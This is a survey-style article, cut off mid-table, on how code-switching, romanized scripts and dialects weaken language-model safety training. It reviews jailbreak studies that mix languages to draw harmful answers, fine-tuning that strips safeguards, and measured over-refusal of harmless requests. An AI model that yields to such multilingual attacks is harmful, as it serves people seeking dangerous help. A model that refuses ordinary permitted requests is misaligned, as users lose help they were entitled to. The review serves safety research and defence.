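# Code-switching, transliteration and nonstandard scripts as gaps in the safety training of language models

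## How people mix languages and scripts, and what safety training covers

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting the next piece of it in very large collections of writing. The companies that release them then add safety training, in which the model learns to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons, abuse and other harms. Most of the public data for that stage is in English, but many users combine two languages in a sentence, type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, or use a dialect that schools do not teach. Researchers therefore test whether a model that refuses a harmful request in standard English also refuses it in these other kinds of writing, and whether it still helps with harmless requests.

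### Mixing, scripts and dialects

Code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence, is common. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha et al., 2025), a survey of 327 studies, cites an estimate that about 43% of the world's population speaks two languages and another 13% speaks three. A speaker can switch between sentences ("The office closes at five. Vuelvo mañana.") or within one ("I have to go back mañana"). Some linguists use "code-switching" only for switches between sentences and "code-mixing" for switches within one, but people often use the terms interchangeably, according to *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao et al., 2026).

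Gupta and colleagues summarize an account of switching within a sentence in which one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammatical frame, including the word order, and the other, the embedded language, supplies words that go into it. Bilinguals also tend to switch at points where the word order of both languages agrees. Software that swaps words one by one can easily break this pattern.

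A script is a writing system. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share the Devanagari script, while Kashmiri is written in both Arabic and Devanagari letters. Romanization means writing a language in Latin letters when its standard script is different. Arabizi is informal Arabic in Latin letters, often with digits for sounds that English lacks. Some groups of users normally type this way. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a Nepali health chatbot whose users wrote 61.0% of their queries in romanized Nepali, 23.2% in Devanagari and 15.8% in English. Romanized text like this has no standard spelling, so writers may spell the same word differently, and different words can end up with the same spelling. The Nepali words for "also" (पनि) and "water" (पानी), for example, can both be written *pani*.

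The table below gives one harmless request in four written forms, that is, four ways to write the same thing.

| Written form | Request |
|---|---|
| English | How do I renew my passport? |
| Hindi in Devanagari | मैं अपने पासपोर्ट का नवीनीकरण कैसे कराऊँ? |
| Romanized Hindi | main apne passport ka navinikaran kaise karaun? |
| Hindi-English | main apna passport renew kaise karun? |

In the last row, Hindi is the matrix language. The verb comes at the end, as Hindi requires, and the English word "renew" is paired with the Hindi verb *karun* ("do"), which carries the grammatical ending. "Passport" is harder to classify, because Hindi borrowed the word long ago and people use it even when they speak only Hindi. Linguists still disagree about where borrowing ends and switching begins.

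Variation also occurs within a single language. A dialect is a regional or social variety with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Egyptian Arabic, for example, differs in all three from the Modern Standard Arabic used in newspapers. Register is the level of formality. A creole is a full language, with native speakers, that grew out of contact between speakers of several other languages. It may take most of its words from English and still have a grammar that English speakers must learn in order to follow.

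### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually change this in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to example requests, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In preference training, each request comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, beyond the gap already present in a frozen copy of the model.

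Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built data of this kind for 12 European languages, with over 4,000 pairs in each. The preferred answer to a harmful prompt is always a refusal, and the rejected answer comes from a model that had stopped refusing after a change to its weights.

A model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse too much, so developers add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) make such requests from templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They replace the dangerous phrase in a prompt with an empty slot, translate the rest, and fill the slot once with a harmful phrase and once with a harmless one. The two prompts are then nearly identical apart from that phrase.

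None of these objectives contains a rule about language. Safety training uses examples in certain written forms, and the model's behaviour on all other forms depends on how far that training generalizes.

Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It can block a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A guard can catch what the main model misses, but it is also trained on labelled text and may have the same gaps. *BanglaShield* (2026) tests for this with prompts in Bangla script, in romanized Bangla, and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Each prompt keeps its label across all three forms, so a change in the classifier's output must come from how the prompt is written. Gaps in guards can also affect training data, because researchers use guards to filter it. Krasnodębska and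 colleagues, for example, kept only refusals that two guard models both labelled safe.

### The coverage hypothesis

The main explanation for failures outside standard English is that safety training covers fewer kinds of writing than pretraining does. Pretraining text comes largely from the web and includes mixed and informal writing, so models learn to understand such writing. Safety data is much smaller and consists mostly of standard text in one language at a time. If this explanation is right, models can answer requests in kinds of writing in which they were never trained to refuse.

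An early version of the argument concerned whole languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of 520 harmful requests in English, but to 79% when an attacker could try machine translations into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and needed only one to work. They described this as mismatched generalization, in which a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

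That weakness has since narrowed. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested newer commercial models with prompts translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. According to a summary in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), single translated requests mostly failed, but conversations over several turns still drew harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language.

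The pretraining half of the hypothesis has some direct support. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that documents mixing English and Chinese made up 0.4% of a large English web collection and about half of a Chinese one. They trained a small model from scratch on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese, then repeated the training with every mixed document replaced by an unmixed one. Without the mixed documents, the model's perplexity on Chinese, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 40.5 to 66.0, and its accuracy on two Chinese benchmarks fell from 37.9% to 32.8%. A small amount of mixed text can therefore help a model considerably. But much of the mixing in the English collection consisted of Chinese words in brackets after their English equivalents, which is unlike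 the way bilingual friends mix languages in text messages.

Models' understanding of mixed and romanized text is also partial. Sheth and colleagues report that multilingual models still do worse on mixed text than on text in one language. Pant and colleagues cite a test on real health messages in which a strong model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 9.5 points lower on romanized Nepali than on Nepali in Devanagari. The hypothesis requires only that the model understand enough to give a harmful answer.

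Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a review in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) searched twelve open English safety collections, containing 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh. Of the 240 combinations of collection and term, 239 had no match. *Yaba*, the name of a drug sold in Bangladesh, never appeared, while "methamphetamine" appeared 290 times. The paper also found a safety gap of 17.0 percentage points between formal and colloquial Bengali, larger than the 13.0 points between English and formal Bengali. This is a good reason to doubt that adding more languages is enough to fix coverage.

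Where safety data for other languages exists, it is often more limited than described. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French and traced some material labeled "native-authored" to machine translation from English. The datasets had no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. Machine translation normally produces standard spelling in the standard script, so even perfect translations would do little to cover romanized or mixed writing.

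Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether wider coverage fixes the problem, using two Llama models that no longer refused harmful prompts. They measured how often such prompts led to harmful answers in six lower-resource languages (those with less available text), including Slovenian and Latvian.

| Preference data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 68.7% | 59.0% |
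| English only | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| All 12 languages | 0.8% | 6.0% |

English data alone produced most of the improvement in both models. The multilingual data helped the larger model a great deal but left the smaller one slightly worse off than English data alone did. The multilingual set also had twelve times as many pairs, which may partly explain the larger model's gain.

Tests of finished models also give uneven results. Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful prompts and compared the results with the English originals. Olmo 3.1, an open model, gave no harmful answers in English but averaged 13.7% in translation. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed under 1% in both, and Llama 3.3 did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). In some models, refusals evidently transfer across languages quite well. However, these were fluent translations into one language at a time, so the study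 did not test mixed or romanized requests. Commercial developers keep most of their safety data private, so for their models the evidence for the hypothesis comes more from behaviour than from counts of training examples.

### From letters to tokens

Another possible source of trouble is the tokenizer, a program set up before the model is trained. It divides text into tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word, and the model handles each token as one unit rather than reading letter by letter. Most current tokenizers choose their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair.

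Suppose the training text contains only "new" five times, "renew" three times, "news" twice, "net" twice and "red" once. At the start, every letter is its own token.

| Step | Most frequent neighbours | Count | New token | "renew" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | r · e · n · e · w |
| 1 | n + e | 12 | ne | r · e · ne · w |
| 2 | ne + w | 10 | new | r · e · new |
| 3 | r + e | 4 | re | re · new |
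| 4 | re + new | 3 | renew | renew |

After four merges, "renew" is a single token, and "renews" is two, *renew* and *s*. All the letters in "sweet" are in the vocabulary, but none of the merges applies to it, so it remains five separate letters. The tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, which gives every text one canonical tokenization, although the vocabulary would usually allow the text to be split in other ways.

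Tokenizers commonly start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they can handle any character. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter takes two and a Devanagari character takes three. *Pani* therefore takes four bytes, while the same word in Devanagari, पानी, has four characters, counting vowel signs, and takes twelve. Before the tokenizer merges any bytes, the word is four tokens in Latin script and twelve in Devanagari. Merging frequent byte pairs closes this gap only if the tokenizer's training text contains enough Hindi for Hindi pairs to rank alongside English ones in frequency.

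When they do not, the text splits into many short tokens. Hindi words in the *BHARATI* (2026) test set average 12.57 bytes, which the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits into an average of 7.59 tokens. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens on newer tokenizers. They used 2,009 English sentences and their Hindi translations for the middle column below, and 10,000 Hindi strings from Wikipedia that native speakers had romanized for the last column. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

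| Tokenizer | Devanagari Hindi: tokens per English token | Romanized Hindi: tokens per Devanagari token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 1.08 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.14 | 1.76 |

For every 100 tokens a Hindi passage takes in Devanagari, the romanized version takes about 40 on GPT-4's tokenizer, 108 on GPT-4o's, which later OpenAI models also use, and 176 on Sarvam-1's, whose merges are devoted to Indian scripts. Mixed Hindi-English posts from social media took only 1.20 to 1.49 times as many tokens as their English translations on every tokenizer.

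Fragmentation therefore cannot generally explain failures on romanized or mixed Hindi, since several tokenizers fragment such text less than standard Hindi. It is a more plausible explanation for failures on rarer scripts. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Odia needs 5.01 times as many tokens as English, and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, needs 13.72 times as many. Fewer tokens do not guarantee better handling, however. Of three small models that Pant and colleagues trained on romanized Nepali, Gemma-2-2B used the fewest tokens per word but scored worst on every measure. It was also the smallest and was pretrained on the least text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

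### Measuring safety in text a model may not understand

A model can respond to a harmful prompt with a harmful answer, a refusal, or a deflection. A deflection neither refuses nor helps, often because the model did not understand the prompt. Researchers build five measures from these outcomes and from tests on harmless prompts.

- **Attack success rate:** the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.
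- **Refusal rate on harmful prompts:** the share that the model declines. High is good.
- **Refusal rate on benign prompts:** the share of harmless requests that the model declines, also called over-refusal or false refusal. Low is good.
- **Deflection rate:** the share of prompts that get neither a refusal nor a relevant answer.
- **Comprehension rate:** the share of prompts that the model can interpret. This needs its own test, such as asking for a translation or checking answers to harmless questions in the same written form.

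Refusal and attack success rates don't add up to 100% when some answers neither refuse a harmful prompt nor comply with it. In the 2023 experiment by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 refused 4.62% of the harmful prompts in Hmong, and attacks succeeded 28.85% of the time. The remaining 66.53% of answers were unclear because they were nonsense, misread the prompt, or translated it back into English. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would think the safeguards had almost completely failed, while someone who saw only the attack success rate would think Hmong was much safer than Zulu, where 53.08% of attacks succeeded.

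Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in romanized text. In each set, model A correctly interprets 95 requests, model B interprets none and model C interprets 20.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: harmful answer | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmful prompts: refusal | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| Harmful prompts: deflection | 5 | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless prompts: helpful answer | 90 | 0 | 18 |
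| Harmless prompts: refusal | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless prompts: deflection | 5 | 100 | 80 |

Model B has the lowest attack success rate and the lowest over-refusal, but it is useless because it gave 100 deflections in each set and no helpful answers. Model C's attack success rate is close to model A's, at 12% against 10%, but model C understood far fewer prompts. If harmful answers come only from prompts that a model understood, dividing attack success by comprehension gives 60% for model C (12 out of 20) and about 11% for model A (10 out of 95). Model C would become much more dangerous if its next version understood romanized text better and nothing else changed.

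When native or fluent speakers checked the prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. Some of the apparent over-refusal on prompt sets like this one may therefore be reasonable caution.

One existing model resembles model B. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without extra Hausa training, on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The automated judge could label an answer only safe or unsafe, and by that standard the model refused every prompt. But the judge also rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in linguistic quality, and on harmless Hausa prompts the model scored 0.256 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. It often did not engage with the Hausa text at all. The researchers then trained four further versions on Hausa safety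 data. All four still refused every harmful prompt, but they also refused between 11.0% and 40.5% of harmless ones.

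## Prompts that mix up to ten languages

Yong and colleagues translated each prompt into one language at a time, whereas Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *CSRT*, mixed many languages in a single sentence. The final version of their paper is titled *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (2025); red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The paper is now often cited for the claim that code-switching weakens safety training, including in *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed text and speech.

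### The ten-language test

Yoo and colleagues started from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with human translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each prompt and asked it to combine them into one query that switches between languages. The queries contain 7.8 languages on average, and about a fifth of their tokens are English. A harmless request in the same style might read "How can 我 rinnovare hộ chiếu yangu before 여행?", which uses six languages to ask how to renew a passport before a trip.

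People don't normally mix as many as ten languages in a message to a chatbot. The results are therefore relevant mainly to attackers, who can generate such text automatically without knowing any of the languages, and much less to people who mix two languages out of habit.

In May and June 2024 the researchers sent the queries to ten models. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each for harm, refusal and comprehension (whether the answer was relevant to the request). One author labelled 120 answers by hand as a check. GPT-4o's harm scores matched these labels much better than those of the guard model Llama Guard (90.4 against 61.0 on the paper's measure of agreement). The table shows the six models with full results.

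| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Javanese | Attack success, mixed | Comprehension, English | Comprehension, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 19.01% | 29.52% | 94.16% | 65.40% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 21.02% | 26.03% | 89.05% | 67.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 8.89% | 3.18% | 95.43% | 80.25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28% | 28.59% | 33.63% | 97.18% | 78.11% |
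| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45% | 41.11% | 46.74% | 90.16% | 85.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13% | 37.17% | 43.17% | 91.08% | 70.18% |

Attack success rates roughly doubled or more than doubled from English to mixed prompts, but much of the rise also appears with prompts written entirely in Javanese. Compared with Javanese, mixing added between 5 and 6 percentage points on four of the models and 10.5 on GPT-3.5. The increase on GPT-3.5 was especially large for kinds of harm that rarely drew harmful answers in English. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.96% to 17.06% for prompts about bias and from zero to 7.63% for hate speech prompts.

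Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception, with a lower rate on mixed prompts than on prompts in Chinese (6.35%), Javanese (8.89%) or Korean (13.40%). The larger Claude 3 Opus showed the same pattern. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the cause is training data. Most MultiJail prompts come from a red-teaming collection that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had published, so Claude may have trained on the English originals. This could explain why its rates are low overall. It is less clear why such training would help more with a ten-language prompt than with a Korean translation of the same prompt, unless the remaining English words were enough to trigger a learned refusal.

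### The 46.7% figure

The abstracts of both versions give the main result as 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, which does not match the table. There, the relative increase ranges from 91% for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 150% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The average attack success rate over the six models rises by 16.2 percentage points, from 14.2% to 30.4%.

The other four models are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Even if none of them had shown any increase, the mean relative increase over all ten would be about 71%. The reported increase matches one entry in the table, the 46.74% attack success rate of Qwen 1.5 7B on mixed prompts, so the paper may have presented a rate as an increase. Other researchers still repeat the figure, including Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*.

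The English baseline also looks odd. Of GPT-4o's answers to the English prompts, 99.18% contained a refusal and 13.65% counted as harmful, so at least 12.8% counted as both. Yoo and colleagues describe answers that combine a refusal with harmful detail, but mainly from Llama 3. For GPT-4o in English, it seems at least as likely that the judge marked some ordinary refusals as harmful. If so, the true rate of harmful answers in English is lower than the table shows, and the size of the increase is uncertain.

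### Whether better understanding makes things worse

GPT-4o's comprehension score fell from 89% in English to 67% on mixed prompts, so it misunderstood the request in about a third of its answers. Dividing attack success by comprehension, as with the hypothetical model C earlier, gives about 39% on mixed prompts and 15% in English, so better comprehension could again lead to more harmful answers. This calculation is rough because the judge counted every plain refusal as comprehension, and a model might refuse a prompt it only partly understood.

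In two other results from the same study, however, better comprehension went with more refusals. When the researchers mixed translations by a language model instead of human translations, GPT-4o's comprehension rose to 87.30%, but its attack success rate fell slightly, from 26.03% to 23.46%, and its refusal rate rose from 54.18% to 67.34%. Yoo and colleagues think that the machine translations used more formal and direct words, which made the harmful intent easier to detect, while the human translators had kept slang. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families, larger models also understood more of the mixed prompts, refused more often and gave fewer harmful answers. Neither result isolates the effect of comprehension, because the machine translations also changed the wording and the larger models may have had better safety training.

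Models also understood mixed-language text better than text in some single languages. On harmless questions, GPT-4o scored 89.43% in English, 70.90% in mixed form and 63.11% in Bengali. The other five models in the table also scored higher on mixed questions than on Bengali ones. The English words in the mixed questions probably help.

### How many languages, and which ones

To test the effect of the number of languages, Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts in every possible combination of two, four, six, eight and ten languages. Their formula gives 160,965 prompts, though the abstract says 16,000. On GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, attack success rose with the number of languages and was highest with all ten. Part of this rise may depend on which languages are present. Only 24 of the 45 possible pairs include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, the low-resource languages in the set, while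 a ten-language prompt includes all three.

To look at resource level directly, they gave each language in prompts built from six languages a weight, from 0 for English to 3 for a low-resource language, and found that attack success rose with the prompt's total weight.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of languages in *Multilingual Blending*. They chose 120 openly harmful questions from three collections, leaving out those whose harm was unclear, such as a MultiJail question about which bike locks best prevent theft. Software translated each word into a language picked at random from a set, then translated the whole question back into English to check that it had kept its meaning. The model had to answer in the same mixture of languages.

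They translated each answer into English and counted it as unsafe if Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, gave it more than 0.3 on any of ten attributes, which include threats and insults but also flirtation. This measure differs from the attack success rate used elsewhere. It could pass calm instructions for a crime as safe, and it would count a useless but insulting answer as unsafe. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's answers that were unsafe for three sets of languages. Each set starts with the pair named at the top and gains one language per row.

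| Number of languages | Dutch and French | English and Chinese | Vietnamese and Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.50% | 4.17% | 23.08% |
| 3 | 20.83% | 6.67% | 26.96% |
| 4 | 18.33% | 12.50% | 24.14% |
| 5 | 24.17% | 9.17% | 19.64% |
| 6 | 20.33% | 6.81% | 20.72% |

The rates peak at three to five languages and then drop. Song and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5, when given more than five languages, sometimes translated the question back into English instead of answering it. With only 120 questions, however, each answer accounts for 0.83 percentage points, so many of the differences within a column reflect only a handful of answers. The choice of languages mattered at least as much as their number. Mixing English and Chinese, which many people do combine, produced 4.17% unsafe answers, hardly more than the 3.33% for Chinese alone.

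The contrast is sharper when the languages are grouped by family. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8% to 18% of questions when all the languages came from one family (Germanic, Romance or Slavic), and to 27% to 31% when the set combined these families. Unsafe answers were also more common with lower-resource languages, which is consistent with Yoo and colleagues' findings, but the resource labels are doubtful. Song and colleagues class Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian as extremely low-resource and Luxembourgish as high-resource, although each of the first three has far more text online than Luxembourgish.

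They also tested the two halves of their method, mixed-language questions and mixed-language answers, separately. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers when it was asked questions in English and told to answer in mixed language. Mixed questions with English answers led to unsafe output in 10% to 16% of cases, and mixing both raised this to between 27% and 31%. Around half or more of the effect therefore depended on explicitly requesting a mixed-language answer, which Yoo and colleagues did not do.

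Resource level seems to matter less when most of the sentence stays in English. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated only the harmful phrase of each prompt into each of 18 languages and compared this with translating the whole prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, full translation worked in about 8% of cases for high-resource languages and in over 70% for lower-resource ones. When only the phrase was translated, the success rate varied much less with resource level. But Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless or irrelevant, so some of the very high rates for languages such as Yoruba, where full translation scored 100%, could reflect misunderstanding.

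### Newer models

Yoo and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled test with fewer languages. They kept the frame of each sentence in English and translated the words that ask for something ("write a script"), the words that describe the harmful content, or both, each into Chinese or Spanish. This gave eight mixed versions of each prompt to compare with the English original. A language model judged the answers to 190 harmful requests.

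| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, range over the eight mixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0–1.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 3.7–10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7–11.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6–25.3% |

On the last three models, every mixed version led to more harmful answers than the English original, though sometimes only slightly. Each prompt contains at most three languages, all high-resource, so the problem isn't limited to unusual combinations or to models from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the prompts in every version, which shows that mixing languages doesn't have to cause this weakness.

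It may also matter which part of the sentence changes language. Gemini gave harmful answers to 9.6% of prompts when only the harmful content was in Spanish and to 3.7% when only the asking words were. Refusals showed a similar pattern clearly on Mistral Small 4, which refused 13.7 percentage points more often when only the asking words were in Spanish than when only the harmful content was. The other differences in refusals were smaller, and none of those for Gemini or DeepSeek remained significant after the statistical correction Zhou and colleagues had planned. The harmful content is also usually longer than the asking words, so translating it puts more foreign text into the prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

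Misunderstanding does not appear to explain the Gemini results. When asked to restate the prompts, Gemini recovered both parts in 70.4% of cases, and the differences in refusal were about the same size among the prompts it restated correctly.

### Confused answers and fine-tuned models

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports on a volunteer project that tested Cohere's multilingual model Tiny Aya Global. The team generated harmful prompts from recent news, mixing English with either Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked them. Many of the model's answers were neither refusals nor clearly harmful. In these cases, the model answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced incoherent text. The team added a third label for these answers, "confused", which largely corresponds to deflection.

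About 30% of the original model's answers were confused. A judge that could only choose between safe and unsafe would have rated 96% of the answers safe, although only 66% were refusals. Counting every answer except a refusal as a successful attack, as Ifebi and colleagues nearly do, would raise the attack success rate from 4% to as much as 34%.

The team then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, as someone might do to remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Confused answers rose to 44–45% in the versions trained on English examples. Harmful answers rose sharply after as few as 50 examples under one training setting and much more slowly under another, so a single test of this kind is weak evidence of how fragile a model is. The project covers only one model and two language pairs so far, and the team had little computing time.

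The team expects confused answers to turn into either refusals or harmful answers as models get better at reading mixed text, but it cannot predict which. The results from Yoo and colleagues give some reason to expect refusals, but they come from models with intact safety training. After harmful fine-tuning, a model that understands more of the prompt may comply more often.

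## Code-switching as bilingual speakers do it

Three studies from 2026 test prompts that mix two languages, on a larger scale than Cohere Labs' volunteers could. Fluent speakers wrote or checked the prompts. The average effects are much smaller than Yoo and colleagues found with ten-language prompts, which roughly doubled attack success. They are also smaller than in some text-only tests that put English words inside another language's grammar.

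### Two European languages, spoken aloud

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that accept spoken input. They translated JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then combined two language versions of each request, taking 40% to 60% of the words from each. This gave ten language pairs, four of which include English. In those four, the other language is the matrix language. A harmless request in this style might be "Wie kann ich my passport before the trip verlängern?", which keeps German word order, with the German verb at the end.

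A reviewer who is native or near-native in all five languages checked every prompt for grammar, natural switch points and clear audio, and the team regenerated those that failed. This check depended on one person's judgement. A speech synthesizer read all the prompts in one voice, with the accent of the matrix language. The sentences take about half their words from each language, which is probably a more even mix than in most everyday speech.

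GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, deflections and harmful answers. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Outcome | One language | English and another | Two non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: harmful answer | 16.39% | 17.01% | 20.92% |
| Harmful prompts: refusal | 81.54% | 79.32% | 69.76% |
| Harmful prompts: deflection | 2.00% | 3.67% | 9.28% |
| Harmless prompts: helpful answer | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |
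| Harmless prompts: refusal | 24.6% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Harmless prompts: deflection | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

Mixing English with another language raised average attack success by only 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (15.3–17.5% and 15.8–18.3%). Six models did worse and three did better. Mixing two non-English languages raised average attack success by 4.5 points, and the interval (19.9–22.0%) does not overlap the one for single languages. However, the intervals were calculated as if all answers were independent. The same 100 requests recur in every language, so the real uncertainty is larger.

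Part of the 4.5-point rise may come from excluding English rather than from mixing languages. English usually had the lowest attack success rate, and it is included in the single-language average but not in the non-English pairs. If the rate for English were 8%, for instance, the other four languages would average 18.5%, and mixing them would raise the rate by only 2.4 points.

Ceccatelli and colleagues compared each model's refusal rate in single languages with its rate in two non-English languages and found a significant fall (p = 0.012). They report no such test for attack success. The same test on their attack success rates gives p = 0.13, mainly because one model, SALMoNN, changed more than any other and in the opposite direction.

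SALMoNN's attack success fell from 24.80% in single languages to 10.67% when requests mixed two non-English languages, and its refusals rose from 72.00% to 84.33%. These changes are weak evidence of better safety, because SALMoNN also refused 69.2% of the harmless requests in those language pairs and helped with only 12.7%. It scored 3.8 out of 100 when transcribing ordinary speech in one language, so it probably could not recognize much of the speech in the requests. Average attack success for the other eight models rose from 15.3% to 22.2%.

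Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust model, giving harmful answers to 4.76% of prompts overall. Mixing in English barely changed its rate (2.72% in single languages, 2.58% mixed), but mixing two non-English languages nearly tripled it, to 7.92%. The model still helped with 74.4% of harmless requests in those pairs, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything. Voxtral, the weakest model, gave harmful answers to 46.80% of prompts in single languages and 49.83% in two non-English ones, so code-switching is evidently not its main problem.

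### Whether misunderstanding explains the rise

Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding cannot explain their results. A model that cannot understand a request is unlikely to give a relevant harmful answer, so worse understanding alone should lead to more deflections and fewer harmful answers. Instead, deflections and harmful answers both increased. Voxtral helped with 68.5% of the harmless requests in two non-English languages, so it clearly understood many of them, and it complied with about half of the harmful ones.

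Misunderstanding accounts for much of the fall in refusals. When prompts mixed two non-English languages instead of using a single language, refusals fell by 11.8 points, while deflections rose by 7.3 and harmful answers by 4.5.

The share of harmless prompts that the models did not deflect is a rough measure of comprehension. Dividing attack success by that share gives about 17% for single languages, 18% for English mixed with another language, and 25% for two non-English languages mixed together. On this estimate, poor comprehension makes the effect of mixing look smaller than it is, which supports the researchers' argument.

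But the argument treats understanding as all or nothing. A model might catch the topic of a request and miss the word that makes it harmful. It would then give an ordinary helpful answer, which the judge could still count as harmful, because its instructions covered any on-topic answer of some value to the harmful goal. Partial misunderstanding could therefore raise attack success. The study's tests of spoken mathematics, transcription and topic recognition do not rule this out, because they used one language at a time.

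The judge was also least reliable on the German-Italian prompts, which matter most to this argument. Two people who speak English, German and Italian labelled 180 answers. Of the answers the judge called harmful, they called about a fifth deflections, but confusion between refusals and harmful answers was very rare. Their agreement with the judge on the German-Italian prompts was 76.7%.

Another experiment in the study suggests that part of the effect of mixing languages may come from having any unexpected material in the sentence. The team added meaningless invented words to the prompts. When these additions were half as long as the original prompt, attack success in single languages rose from 16.39% to 23.55%, a larger increase than mixing two non-English languages had caused. With both mixing and invented words, it reached 25.48%.

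The team also tried a simple defence, instructing the models to restate unclear or mixed-language requests in English and check the intent before answering. Harmful answers became less common on seven of the nine models, but GPT-4o's fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 89.3%.

### English mixed with six African languages

European languages are well represented in training data. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes English with six African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba). People in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful requests in English about local matters such as exam fraud and mobile-money scams. The team dropped requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, and native speakers adapted the rest to each language and region. A language model drafted the mixed versions, and one bilingual native speaker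 per language rewrote any that sounded unnatural.

Akinode and colleagues compare the mixed prompts with the same prompts written entirely in the African language. Their results also allow a comparison with English, at least for the five models below. All African-language and mixed figures are averages over the six languages.

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, African languages | Attack success, mixed | Deflection, African languages | Deflection, mixed |
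|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
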